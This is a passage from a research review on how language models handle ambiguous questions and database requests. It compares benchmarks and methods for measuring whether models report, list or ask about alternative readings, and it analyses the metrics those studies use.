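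| | All computable sets | Cutoffs and negation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% | 32 of 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 33 of 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% | 14 of 38 |

The models differed much less in their ability to compute the readings, answering 80% to 98% of the specific requests correctly. When a model left a reading out of its answer to an open request, it could compute that reading in 72% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the missing readings were therefore unreported rather than unknown.

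The overall percentages would be lower without the cutoff sets. Most of those requests give a number "as the cutoff" without "above" or "at least", which makes the ambiguity fairly obvious. Haiku's 33 successes on these sets must be roughly half or more of its total. No model returned both readings for more than one of the tie sets. Sonnet returned both for 68% of the averaging sets and 43% of the counting sets. With ties and counting, the choice between readings depends on a detail of the SQL that the request never mentions, so the ambiguity is harder to notice from the wording.

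Depending on the model, the models mentioned that the request left something open in 38% to 70% of all sets. When a model mentioned the choice and could compute both readings, it still gave only one of them in 10% to 65% of cases, with Luna doing so most often. This is a good deal better than not mentioning the choice, because the user at least knows to ask. When the models described their own queries, the descriptions were accurate in at least 99% of responses.

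On the specific requests, no model offered the other reading as an alternative, and each model described the choice as open at most once in 204 responses. So the models could recognize when the wording had settled the choice, and their omissions on open requests don't look like a side effect of avoiding false alarms on specific ones.

### Which reading a model chooses by default

On the sets about ties and counting, the models' main answers usually followed the same reading as the recorded queries in BIRD and Spider. Queries that follow this reading return a fixed number of rows and ignore ties, or count joined rows instead of distinct people or things. Of the main answers that followed either reading, 76% to 91% followed this one, depending on the model.

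The conventional query is also the simpler one, so the models may have chosen it just because its SQL is shorter. On BIRD's own questions about ties and counting, the same models chose the other reading more often than the conventional one. A user who has learned a model's default therefore can't rely on it for later questions.

Asking repeatedly didn't help much. For 55 randomly chosen sets, Xu and colleagues asked each model for only a query, five times per set. No model's five queries covered both readings for more than 14 sets, while Sonnet covered both for 34 in a single response to the full prompt. The comparison is slightly unfair to repeated sampling because the short prompt didn't ask for alternatives. But it suggests that a few more attempts will mostly produce the same reading again.

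### Unreported readings that the model may not have noticed

Xu and colleagues describe these omissions as failures to report, which is right in the sense that the models could compute the missing readings. But a correct answer to a specific request shows that a model can use a reading once someone has spelled it out, not that it had considered both readings and left one out. A student who had never thought about weighted averages could still divide the average price by the average duration when told to.

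Models sometimes notice a reading they leave out, but there is also evidence that they sometimes don't. A model that mentions an open choice and then gives one answer has noticed the ambiguity. Qwen3-32B also noticed it when it listed two readings of the Chinese phrase about damaged machinery and then dismissed one. The repeated samples fit better with models not noticing the missing reading. For the silent responses, which were the most common outcome for Haiku and Luna, the published results can't show whether the model noticed the ambiguity.

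Whether a model fails to notice a second reading or notices it and leaves it out, the user gets the wrong impression that the request had only one answer. But the remedy may differ. A model that notices the reading may only need an instruction to report it, while a model that doesn't notice it needs a separate step that looks for ambiguity.

### The same split on AMBROSIA

AMBROSIA pairs each ambiguous question with a rewrite for each reading, so Xu and colleagues could make the same comparison there, using 120 ambiguous questions per model. From the rewrites, the models could compute 49% to 66% of the readings they had missed, so about a third to half of the misses were readings they couldn't compute even when the question was specific.

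That is a larger share than on the request sets, and AMBROSIA's rewrites may be part of the reason. A rewrite can settle the ambiguity but leave something else unclear, such as whether two groups belong in one table. A model can then fail on the rewrite even though it could have written the query from a fuller description. AMBROSIA's figures may therefore understate how many of the missed readings the models could compute. SpecBridge's specific requests, by contrast, come from descriptions that cover every step.

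When a model answered every rewrite of a question correctly, it still returned all the readings of the original only 12% to 28% of the time. The large gap between the answers models can compute and the ones they report therefore also appears in questions that other researchers wrote, where the ambiguity is in the wording rather than in a calculation.

### The answers that one model can reach

With factual questions, what a model can report depends heavily on what it knows. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about a "national championship". A model that knows about national championships in both tennis and golf can see that the question is ambiguous, while a model that knows about only one has no reason to. The paper uses the term "perceived ambiguity" for how ambiguous a question is to a particular model.

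To measure it, they have the model rewrite the question $x$ with more detail, as $\hat{x}$, and compare the average entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of the two versions:

$$\text{information gain} = \mathcal{H}_x - \mathcal{H}_{\hat{x}}$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. If the model has learned enough to add useful detail, the rewritten question should have lower entropy, and a large drop counts as a sign of ambiguity. The method produces one number per question, so it can't show which readings the model has learned.

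Tang and colleagues measure which readings of a question a model can answer. $W$ is the set of all valid answers to the question, and the model-realizable set $M$ is the subset that a given model can reliably produce. For the question about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, $W$ contains Sterling Holloway and Scarlett Johansson. If a model knows only the 2016 film, its $M$ contains only Johansson.

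To find $M$, Tang and colleagues give the model each recorded rewrite ten times. They add the recorded answer to $M$ if at least nine responses match it. For database requests, they ask five times and require four matches. These rewrites serve the same purpose as SpecBridge's specific requests, but Xu and colleagues count a reading as computable after one correct answer.

The formal definition is slightly different. A valid answer is in $M$ if the model gives it more than a negligible probability in response to the original question, so an answer that the model knows but would never give to that open question is not realizable. The test with rewrites does include such answers, which makes it useful for finding what a model knows but leaves out.

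### CircleClar step by step

Outside a benchmark, nobody has the recorded rewrites, so Tang and colleagues also developed a way to estimate $M$ without them. Their method, CircleClar, goes from an answer to a clarified question and back again. For factual questions, it works as follows:

1. Ask the model six times to list every answer that could be correct, and pool the lists. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, groups answers that mean the same thing.
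2. For each candidate answer, ask the model to write a clarified question to which that candidate would be the only answer. The question must not give the answer away.
3. Ask the model to answer the clarified question ten times.
4. Keep the candidate if it is the most frequent answer and appears in at least six of the ten responses.

Suppose a model lists Holloway, Johansson and Phil Harris as voices of the snake. Harris voiced the bear in the 1967 film, so when the model tries to write a question about the snake whose answer is Harris, it will probably ask about that film. If it then answers "Sterling Holloway", Harris is removed from the list. With three candidates, this takes 6 + 3 × 11 = 39 requests to the model, not counting the ones that compare answers.

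The check can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. It also can't recover a reading that never appeared in the six lists, even if the model could have answered a question about it.

The number of answers that remain can guide what the model does next. If none remain, it should say that it doesn't know, if one remains, it should answer, and if two or more remain, it should ask the user which reading they meant. In most of Tang and colleagues' tests, this rule chose the right response more often than asking the model directly what to do. But the tests also used the size of $M$ to define the right response, so a model that knew only about the 2016 film was counted as correct when it answered without asking, even though the user might have meant the 1967 film.

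### One list or fifty single answers

Tang and colleagues compared CircleClar with simpler methods on AmbigQA-HQ, their hand-corrected set of 100 questions. In one simpler method, the model lists all plausible answers once. In another, it gives a single answer 50 times, and the distinct answers form the set. They also adapted ICE, an older method that has the model write clarified versions of the question, then collects answers to each. "Exact" is the share of questions for which the output matched $M$ exactly.

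| | GPT-5.5: precision | Recall | Exact | GPT-5.4 mini: precision | Recall | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 single answers | 84.2 | 58.0 | 21 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 24 |
| One list | 79.2 | 68.6 | 35 | 60.3 | 74.6 | 28 |
| ICE | 78.5 | 84.8 | 50 | 69.1 | 75.8 | 31 |
| CircleClar | 80.9 | 67.6 | 35 | 81.9 | 75.5 | 54 |

Asking GPT-5.5 once for a list recovered more readings than asking it 50 times for one answer. The single-answer prompt told the model not to list alternatives, so this result, like that of Xu and colleagues' experiment with repeated queries, partly reflects the effect of the instruction. Still, if GPT-5.5 had chosen freely among the readings it knew, 50 attempts would have produced many more of them.

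CircleClar nearly doubled GPT-5.4 mini's exact matches compared with a single list, mainly by removing wrong answers. It made almost no difference for GPT-5.5, whose lists already contained fewer wrong answers.

ICE had by far the best recall with GPT-5.5. The model found many more of the answers it could reach when it wrote out the readings before answering, which also helped GPT-5 on DeepAmbigQA. Tang and colleagues chose ICE's cutoff separately for each model and dataset to get the best scores, which gives it some advantage. But a 16-point gain in recall is hard to explain by the cutoff alone, and suggests GPT-5.5's single list left out readings the model could have found by itself.

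GPT-5.5 also rarely added extra answers to its lists. On 100 AmbigQA questions labeled as unambiguous, a single list matched $M$ exactly 84% of the time, compared with 86% for the 50 single answers. For GPT-5.4 mini, asking for a list lowered the exact-match rate from 77% to 59%.

### Why weak models get high recall

GPT-5.4 mini scores higher on recall than GPT-5.5 in three of the four rows above, but it doesn't necessarily find more readings. Tang and colleagues measure recall against each model's own $M$, so a model with less knowledge has fewer answers to find. If $M$ contains only the model's default answer, giving that answer is enough for 100% recall.

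Recall also counts as 100% when $M$ is empty, whatever the model outputs. If $M$ is empty for a share $e$ of the questions, and the model's average recall on the others is $r$, the reported figure is

$$\text{reported recall} = e + (1-e)\,r$$

A model that knew no answer to 80% of the questions, and found only a quarter of its reachable answers on the rest, would have a reported recall of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85%. On 1,000 questions from the uncorrected AmbigQA, Qwen3-4B had a recall of 85.0% with a single list, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.5. Qwen3-4B's precision was only 15.6%, compared with 54.9% for GPT-5.5, which is consistent with a small model often having no correct answer to list.

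These recall figures are therefore useful for comparing methods on the same model, but misleading for ranking models. A better table would leave out questions with an empty $M$ and report the average size of $M$ next to recall.

### Why the two studies sound so different

The results of Xu and colleagues and those of Tang and colleagues conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. The first group concludes that models make choices without telling the user, while the second is struck by how well large models do when they simply list the possible answers.

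In their prompts, Tang and colleagues told the models to list every distinct answer that could be correct, while Xu and colleagues asked for a main query, with alternatives only where the request supported them, and warned against inventing any. Xu and colleagues' instructions are closer to what a careful assistant should do, but they leave it up to the model whether to mention a second reading.

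The measures differ even more. Xu and colleagues consider only sets for which the model can compute both readings, and give no credit for returning one. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model's $M$ is empty for 5, has one answer for 10 and has two answers for 85. If the model always gives exactly one of the answers it can reach, its recall by Tang and colleagues' measure is

$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 10 \times 1 + 85 \times 0.5}{100} = 57.5\%$$

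The invented model scores 0% on Xu and colleagues' measure. GPT-5.5's recall of 58.0% from 50 single answers is almost the same as the invented model's recall, so it is weak evidence that the samples included many second readings. The 68.6% from a single list is better evidence, since it also came from GPT-5.5 on the same sets.

The kind of question also matters. "The Jungle Book" is the title of two films, and a model that has information on both has a good chance of listing both, but nothing in a request for the top 10 films points to a possible tie for tenth place. Tang and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they asked GPT-5.5 for queries covering all the readings of 96 AMBROSIA requests, the output matched $M$ exactly for only 11.5% of them, compared with 35% on AmbigQA-HQ, even though the AMBROSIA prompt listed common causes of ambiguity.

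The models Xu and colleagues tested returned every reading for 12% to 28% of the AMBROSIA questions for which they could answer every rewrite. The two groups used different models, and an exact match also rules out extra queries, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But on the one dataset both groups used, neither found models that reliably list the readings they can compute.

### Disputed facts

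A model can also leave out an answer when the question has only one reading. ElephantBench, by Pan and colleagues, tests models' memory of disputed facts, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth, with 1,094 questions. The prompt asks for all the values the model recalls from reputable sources. Kimi-K3, the best of 32 models, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and one for another 45.3%. ElephantBench has no separate question for each account, so these figures don't show whether a model didn't know the missing account or knew it and left it out. Both seem to happen. Models gave both accounts more often when more web pages supported the rarer one, which suggests that some accounts were missing from memory. But a small Qwen3.5 model gave both 1817 and 1818 as Frederick Douglass's year of birth with reasoning switched off, and only 1818 with it switched on, so it must have known the year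 it left out. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, raising its share of complete answers by 14 percentage points, probably because it helped the model recall accounts it already knew.

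## Benchmarks in which the model may ask the user

In the tests by Xu and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, models had to answer from the request alone. In ordinary use, a model can also ask the user what they meant. In benchmarks that test this, a typical item has an ambiguous request, a clarifying question, the replies a user might give, and the right answer after each reply. Each reply corresponds to one reading, so the replies and answers together form a reference set. Some benchmarks contain only the request and the question.

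### Abg-CoQA and CLAMBER

*Abg-CoQA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contains conversations about a passage in which an ambiguous question is paired with a clarifying question and an answer for each reading. One passage describes Meryl Streep's role in *Out of Africa*, and someone asks "What did she do?" The clarifying question is whether "she" means Streep or her character. The answer for the character is that she tries to run a coffee plantation and has an affair, while the answer for Streep is that she has acted in theatre, film and television.

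Abg-CoQA has 8,615 questions, and crowdworkers marked 994 of them as ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata count an average of 2.21 answers per ambiguous question, with a maximum of four.

Many of these questions are ambiguous only because the researchers shortened the conversations. They searched an older dataset, CoQA, for questions that a model answered correctly with the whole conversation but not with just the last turn or two. They then showed annotators only the short version. A reader of the whole conversation might have known who "she" was, so the 994 questions are weak evidence of how often real conversations are ambiguous.

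The annotators also found the task hard. When two workers judged whether the same 68 questions were ambiguous, Cohen's kappa was only 0.26. In a sample of 50 items for which two workers each wrote a clarifying question, 26% of the pairs of questions were about different ambiguities.

Guo and colleagues scored three abilities separately, using models that are now very old. The best F1 for detecting ambiguity was 23.6%. The best model at writing clarifying questions produced a helpful one for 56% of a sample. When answering after the user's reply, the best model had a word-overlap F1 of 40.1%, compared with 75.2% for people. In one conversation about two books, the models answered "green" whichever book the user specified.

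Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, built a larger benchmark of about 12,000 queries, mostly by adapting existing datasets, including AmbigQA. Each query has a label (ambiguous or not), and the ambiguous ones have a clarifying question, but there are no replies or answers. Five language experts checked the items. The ambiguous queries fall into eight categories, and these examples come from six of them:

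| Query | Clarifying question | Readings it names |
|---|---|---|
| Tell me about the source of Nile | The Nile river or the board game? | 2 |
| When did he land on the moon? | Who is "he"? | 0 |
| Suggest me some gifts for my mother | What are your mother's preferences? | 0 |
| How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup? | Which year? | 0 |
| Tell me how to reach New York | Where do you start from? | 0 |
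| Who played Thanos in *Guardians of the Galaxy*? | The TV series, the 2014 film or the Telltale series? | 3 |

The other two categories are queries about things unfamiliar to the model, such as a "Samsung Chromecast", and instructions whose examples fit two different rules.

ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) was the best of the five models tested. Averaged over four ways of prompting, it labeled 54% of the queries correctly, while random guessing would get 50%. The smaller models called most queries ambiguous. Human judges found ChatGPT's clarifying questions helpful in at most 53% of cases. When its questions failed on queries missing a detail, such as a year or a starting point, it had most often asked about the wrong detail. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are only of historical interest.

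### What a clarifying question shows

Four of the six clarifying questions in the table don't mention any specific reading. A model can ask "Which year?" because the request lacks a date, even if it can't identify when Argentina played or how many goals it scored. The question shows only that the model treated the request as ambiguous. A list of answers by year would show that it had found the readings.

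Clarifying questions written by people often name few readings too. Guo and colleagues classified a sample of 50 from Abg-CoQA. About 47% checked a single guess ("Do you mean before the accident?"), 43% offered a choice between two or more possibilities, and 10% only asked for more information. A question that checks one guess can imply another reading, as "before the accident" implies "after the accident". But 11% of all the ambiguous items have only one recorded reply, mostly because the annotator was confirming a guess that was very likely right.

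A benchmark that scores only the clarifying question can't show how many readings a model found or whether it could have used the reply. Su and Healey (2026) tested the second point in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, using PACIFIC, a dataset of conversations about financial documents. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model almost never asked for clarification. After training on PACIFIC's examples, they asked on 68% and 71% of the ambiguous turns, respectively. But when they asked, Llama's final answer was right only 28% of the time and Qwen's only 18%.

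Su and Healey conclude that answering after clarification is the main bottleneck. Their figures don't fully separate bad answers from bad questions, because a model got credit for asking even if it asked about the wrong thing. GPT-4o played the user and replied "irrelevant" to questions that didn't match the recorded one. Some of the wrong final answers must have come from bad questions, and others from misreading a table or getting the arithmetic wrong. Still, learning when to ask was clearly much easier than learning to ask a useful question and then answer.

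### Calling a question ambiguous and asking about it

Su and Cardie asked ten models whether AmbigQA questions were ambiguous, and also had them answer the questions. A small model, GPT-5-nano, checked whether each response contained a clarifying question. The sample had 575 questions with several recorded answers and 425 with one. Six of the ten models were from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba.

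The table shows results for six of the models without retrieved passages. The Claude models are version 3.5 in the paper's text but version 4.5 in one of its tables.

| | Judged ambiguous: several answers | Judged ambiguous: one answer | Asked: several answers | Asked: one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
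| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing". Their evidence for the "not showing" part is convincing. GPT-4o called four fifths of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked for clarification on only about one in two hundred. When the prompt included Wikipedia passages, most models asked less often and none asked more often.

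The "knowing" part is weaker. Qwen2.5 14B labeled nearly the same share of ambiguous and unambiguous questions as ambiguous, so its judgments barely indicate which questions have several answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet separated the two kinds best, by about 24 percentage points. The judging prompt also defined ambiguity and asked for the possible interpretations, which may have helped models notice readings they would not have considered while answering.

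GPT-5-nano's labels are also inconsistent. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as containing a refusal. By those labels, at least 99.2% of the responses were plain answers, but it labeled only 91.7% that way. Differences of one or two percentage points in how often models asked are therefore not very reliable. The main finding still holds, because even if every response not labeled a plain answer had contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would have asked one for only 8% of the ambiguous questions.

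A model can also acknowledge the ambiguity without asking about it. A response that gave Sterling Holloway for the 1967 *Jungle Book* and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one would count as an answer without a clarifying question, even though it covers both films.

### One simulated user per reading

A benchmark with thousands of conversations can't easily use people to answer the model's questions, so researchers have a program play the user. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) judged a clarifying question by whether it let the model give each possible user the answer that user expected.

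*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation on one simulated user per reading. It expands 1,142 ambiguous AmbigQA questions into 3,649 conversations, 1,141 AMBROSIA requests into 2,689, and 747 chart requests from the nvBench 2.0 dataset into 2,251. All users who share a question open with the same request, so a model that always assumes the dominant reading gets one of them right and the others wrong.

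Each simulated user has a short list of preferences that settles the request. If a request mentions "seniority", for example, one user's list might contain "seniority means age" and an age limit, while another's might define seniority as rank. The list must leave exactly one solution, and removing any item must make the request ambiguous again. Users have an average of 1.26 preferences for AmbigQA and 1.55 for charts.

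A conversation lasts up to ten turns:

1. If the model asks about something on the list, the user replies with that preference.
2. If it asks about anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgment.
3. If it gives a solution that goes against a preference, the user corrects it by stating that preference.
4. If the solution fits all the preferences, the conversation ends.

The restricted replies make the results depend less on which model plays the user. When Dutta and colleagues let the simulated user reply more freely, as in an ordinary simulator, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 63% with GPT-5 as the user and 45% with Phi-4, a much smaller Microsoft model. With restricted replies, it was 62% with either model.

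They count three kinds of error. An incorrect assumption is a preference that the user had to supply as a correction because the model hadn't asked. A repeated clarification is a question that the model has already asked or the user has already settled. An irrelevant clarification is a question about something that isn't on the user's list, and it costs less early in the conversation. If the request has $I$ sensible readings and $r$ of the user's $|P|$ preferences are already settled, the penalty is

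$$\frac{1}{I^{\,1 - r/|P|}}$$

With four readings and two preferences, the penalty for an irrelevant question is 1/4 at the start, 1/2 after one preference is settled, and 1 after both are settled. The Clean Interaction Rate is the share of conversations with none of the three errors.

The next table shows results for the two strongest models when they were given no guidance about ambiguity. The column "one fixed reading" gives the clean rate a model would get if it never asked and always assumed one recorded reading of each request. This rate is the number of requests divided by the number of users.

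| | One fixed reading | Claude Opus 4.6: clean | GPT-5.4: clean | Claude Opus 4.6: accuracy | GPT-5.4: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 31.3% | 30.5% | 31.8% | 65.1% | 63.5% |
| AMBROSIA | 42.4% | 37.6% | 36.0% | 53.5% | 66.2% |
| nvBench 2.0 | 33.2% | 19.2% | 19.9% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

On AmbigQA, both models did almost exactly as well as a model that picks one reading and answers. They may not have picked the same reading each time, since a different guess for every user would give the same average. On charts they did considerably worse, so their first attempt must often have matched none of the recorded readings. A chart request can leave several choices open, such as the type of chart and which column goes on which axis, and one wrong guess is enough to make the conversation fail.

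The accuracy columns, by contrast, measure how well the model answers once it knows which reading the user meant, because Dutta and colleagues count accuracy after the user has corrected any wrong assumptions. Most of the remaining errors probably come from missing facts or faulty SQL, much like errors on disambiguating rewrites.

### Asking too little and too much

Dutta and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions about when to ask. Self-Ask has the model consider whether it needs a follow-up question. Intent-Sim samples likely intentions and checks whether they vary enough to justify a question. The researchers wrote the DisPO prompt with an AI coding assistant, after the assistant had reviewed 600 conversations for recurring mistakes. The error counts below are averages per AmbigQA conversation.

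| Instruction | Turns | Incorrect assumptions | Repeated | Irrelevant | Clean: AmbigQA | Clean: AMBROSIA | Clean: charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Self-Ask | 1.96 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 30.3% | 37.5% | 26.0% |
| Intent-Sim | 1.85 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 29.6% | 35.8% | 20.6% |
| Always clarify | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% | 17.4% | 29.6% |
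| DisPO | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% | 44.8% | 32.0% |

Telling the model to clarify everything cut incorrect assumptions by two thirds but more than doubled the length of conversations. The model often kept asking about a point that the user had already settled. For example, after a user explained which sense of "why" they meant, it asked about finer and finer versions of the same distinction.

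DisPO did best on all three datasets. Its rules include asking about every open point in one turn, accepting the user's reply as final, and not assuming the best-known reading. Even so, about 60% of the AmbigQA conversations contained an error.

It is harder to say how DisPO would work in practice. The prompt tells the model that the queries are ambiguous, and in this test they all were. The results don't show how often the model would ask for clarification when a query was already clear. The researchers also developed the prompt on conversations from the same three datasets.

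Simulated users also have the faults of the reference sets they are built from. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) also builds users from AmbigQA, and one of them asks "What is the dog called in midsomer murders?" but wants to know the dog's breed, which hardly anyone asking that question would mean. Annotators can also make the opposite mistake and miss a valid reading. If AmbigQA separates a question's answers only by season, and a model asks whether the user means the American or the British broadcast, Dutta and colleagues' scoring marks the model's question as irrelevant. A real user might welcome it, or at least explain what they wanted.

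### Satisfied users and recall

If a model gives every simulated user of a question the same first reply, the share of them who find their answer in it is the reply's recall over readings. Recall and the users' eventual success differ once the model can ask a question or the user can correct it. Take AmbigQA's question about when the new *Family Guy* season comes out, with one user for each of seasons 14, 15 and 16:

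| What the model does | Recall of first reply | Clean conversations | Right answer in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the season 16 date, then accepts corrections | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Lists all three dates with their seasons | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Asks "Which season?" and knows all three dates | 0/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Asks "Which season?" and knows only the season 16 date | 0/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |

The model that lists every reading has perfect recall but a poor clean rate. Dutta and colleagues didn't test lists, but they say they would treat one as a series of separate answers, each with its own assumption. Only the user whose season came first would then have a clean conversation. This seems too harsh, because reading three labeled dates takes a few seconds, much less time than correcting a model twice.

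The last two rows have the same clean rate because giving the wrong date for the right season isn't one of the three errors. The model in the last row can produce only one of the three answers. Its final answers show this only because there is a user for every season, and its question and clean rate don't show it at all.

### When to ask and when to list

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put guessing, asking and listing on one scale. They score a conversation by the accuracy of the user's final answer, from 0 to 100, minus a cost $\alpha$ for each clarifying question and a cost $\beta$ for each word of the model's final answer:

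$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \cdot \text{questions} - \beta \cdot \text{words}$$

Asking the user is better than guessing if it raises expected accuracy by more than $\alpha$, and so is listing the possible readings if it raises accuracy by more than the penalty for the extra words.

Suppose that a request has $n$ equally likely readings, the model can answer all of them, and each extra answer takes $w$ words. Leaving out the words of one answer, which every option needs, guessing scores $100/n$, asking scores $100 - \alpha$ and listing scores $100 - \beta w(n-1)$. Listing therefore beats asking as long as

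$$n < 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta w}$$

If a question costs 20 points and each extra answer costs 5, the scores are:

| Readings | Guess | Ask | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 95 |
| 4 | 25 | 80 | 85 |
| 6 | 17 | 80 | 75 |

These figures are invented, but they show why the number of readings matters. Each added reading increases the burden of a list, while the burden of a single question is the same for two readings as for six. Saparina and Lapata, who prefer lists, expect at most five readings per request and suggest that clarification may suit larger numbers better. Abg-CoQA's average of 2.21 answers is well within that range, and researchers have since trained models to list them.

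Asking also makes more sense when each answer is long. Three dates fit on one line, but three long programs would be tedious to compare, and the model would have to write two that the user didn't want. Berant and colleagues point out that lists are awkward on a small screen or when read aloud, for instance to someone driving. A list is better when nobody is there to reply, such as when another program uses the output, or when the user may not know enough to answer a question. Someone who doesn't know that a film had a separate premiere can't easily say which release date they want, but they can pick one from a list with explanations.

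Often one reading is much more likely than the rest. If 95% of users mean the same thing, guessing scores 95 on Berant and colleagues' scale, so a question that deducts 20 points can't be worth asking. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) suggests that web searchers skip the clarifying question for ambiguous queries because the top results often already cover the most common meaning. A question may still be worth asking if a wrong guess could do serious harm.

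If the model can answer every reading, the formula leaves out another advantage of asking. The user's reply to an open question can contain a reading that the model hadn't found and so couldn't have listed. For example, no model could list every gift that might suit somebody's mother, so the obvious thing to do is ask what she likes.

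## Experiments that try to raise recall

Researchers have tried to recover missed readings with new prompts, repeated samples, extra steps and further training. Their results are also evidence about why models leave readings out. If a new prompt recovers a reading, the model could already produce it. If only training works, the cause is harder to identify, because training can add a skill or make a model use one it already had.

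### Asking for every reading

Saparina and Lapata gave the small Qwen3 4B Instruct model three prompts. In the first, they asked for an answer and didn't mention ambiguity. In the second, they asked for up to five answers if the question had several readings. In the third, they asked for the same list but told the model to analyse the question first. In the table, "clear" questions are those with one recorded answer.

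| | Abg-CoQA: recall | Full coverage | Precision, clear | AMBROSIA: recall | Full coverage | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 35.0 | 10.6 | 67.6 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 56.3 |
| List | 41.5 | 14.6 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 0.8 | 42.4 |
| Analysis, then list | 58.5 | 35.8 | 40.2 | 23.8 | 2.3 | 57.2 |

On the Abg-CoQA conversations, the third prompt led the model to give many readings it had left out, so it could already produce them. Most of the gain appeared only when the model analysed the question first. The model also listed more unnecessary answers to clear questions, which lowered its precision from 67.6% to 40.2%.

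No prompt helped the small model much on AMBROSIA, where each answer is a database query. A larger model, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, did better. Its recall rose from 35.2% when it listed only queries to 46.2% when it also wrote out the reading behind each one, and its full coverage rose from 8.4% to 18.3%. Writing out the readings seems to have overloaded the small model, whose accuracy on clear questions fell from 58.3% to 22.0%.

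Repeated sampling recovered few readings here too. Ten samples with the first prompt raised the small model's recall on Abg-CoQA only from 35.0% to 43.8%, and they never covered every reading of an AMBROSIA question. Saparina and Lapata conclude that a model's output distribution doesn't inherently capture ambiguity.

That conclusion goes too far, because their sampling settings discard unlikely continuations. At each step, the sampler keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches 80%. If two readings diverge at one token, and the model gives one 85% and the other 15%, the sampler always chooses the first. Ten samples would therefore look the same whether the second reading had a probability of 15% or zero.

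### Longer reasoning

A short analysis helped on Abg-CoQA, but longer reasoning mostly didn't. The table compares Qwen3's Instruct variants with its Thinking variants, which reason for longer. The models listed readings with their answers, and each cell gives recall followed by full coverage.

| | 4B Instruct | 4B Thinking | 235B Instruct | 235B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | 62.3 / 45.5 | 46.2 / 31.7 | 63.1 / 45.5 | 66.2 / 50.4 |
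| AMBROSIA | 22.5 / 3.8 | 16.9 / 3.1 | 46.2 / 18.3 | 37.3 / 12.2 |
| AmbiQT | 20.5 / 9.3 | 20.7 / 12.2 | 60.5 / 38.2 | 51.8 / 38.1 |

Saparina and Lapata examined the reasoning and found that the Thinking models often kept returning to the same reading of an Abg-CoQA question instead of generating others. The two variants were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning length.

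GPT-5.4 allows a cleaner test because the same model can run at three levels of reasoning effort. Its full coverage on AMBROSIA was 8.4% at low effort, 14.5% at medium and 16.0% at high. The gain from low to high was only about ten of the 131 ambiguous questions. Precision fell from 53.2% to 45.7%, so the model also wrote more wrong queries.

### Listing the readings before answering

Instead of asking one model to do everything, Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, split the work into three steps:

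1. Llama 3.1 8B lists the readings of a question in plain English.
2. A fine-tuned copy of the same model adds any readings missing from the list, or states that the list is complete.
3. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model specialised in code, writes a query for each reading.

To train the second model, the researchers had to know which readings the first one tends to miss. They ran the queries for the first model's listed readings and compared the results with those of the recorded queries. If a recorded query's results had no match, they trained the second model to include that query's reading in its output.

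The training questions were made in the same way as AmbiQT's, so AMBROSIA was new to the system. The table shows how often each method found at least one recorded query and how often it found all of them.

| | AmbiQT: at least one | AmbiQT: all | AMBROSIA: at least one | AMBROSIA: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to write queries directly | 62.3 | 12.3 | 29.4 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuned to write queries directly | 82.1 | 63.2 | 38.0 | 0.4 |
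| Readings listed first | 81.8 | 26.0 | 81.9 | 16.9 |
| Readings listed, missing ones added | 92.3 | 53.2 | 84.4 | 18.8 |

The large apparent benefit of listing the readings first may come partly from using a bigger model to write the SQL. Llama 3.1 8B also writes the SQL in the first two rows, while the much larger code model writes it in the other two. The list probably does help, because the full method still found every reading for 10.9% of the AMBROSIA questions with a 7-billion-parameter code model.

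Even when the researchers gave the large code model AMBROSIA's own rewrites, so no recorded reading was missing, it wrote every query correctly for only 49.0% of the questions. It found at least one recorded query for 75.2%, compared with 84.4% when it used the machine-written readings. The machine-written lists were longer, which may have given it more chances.

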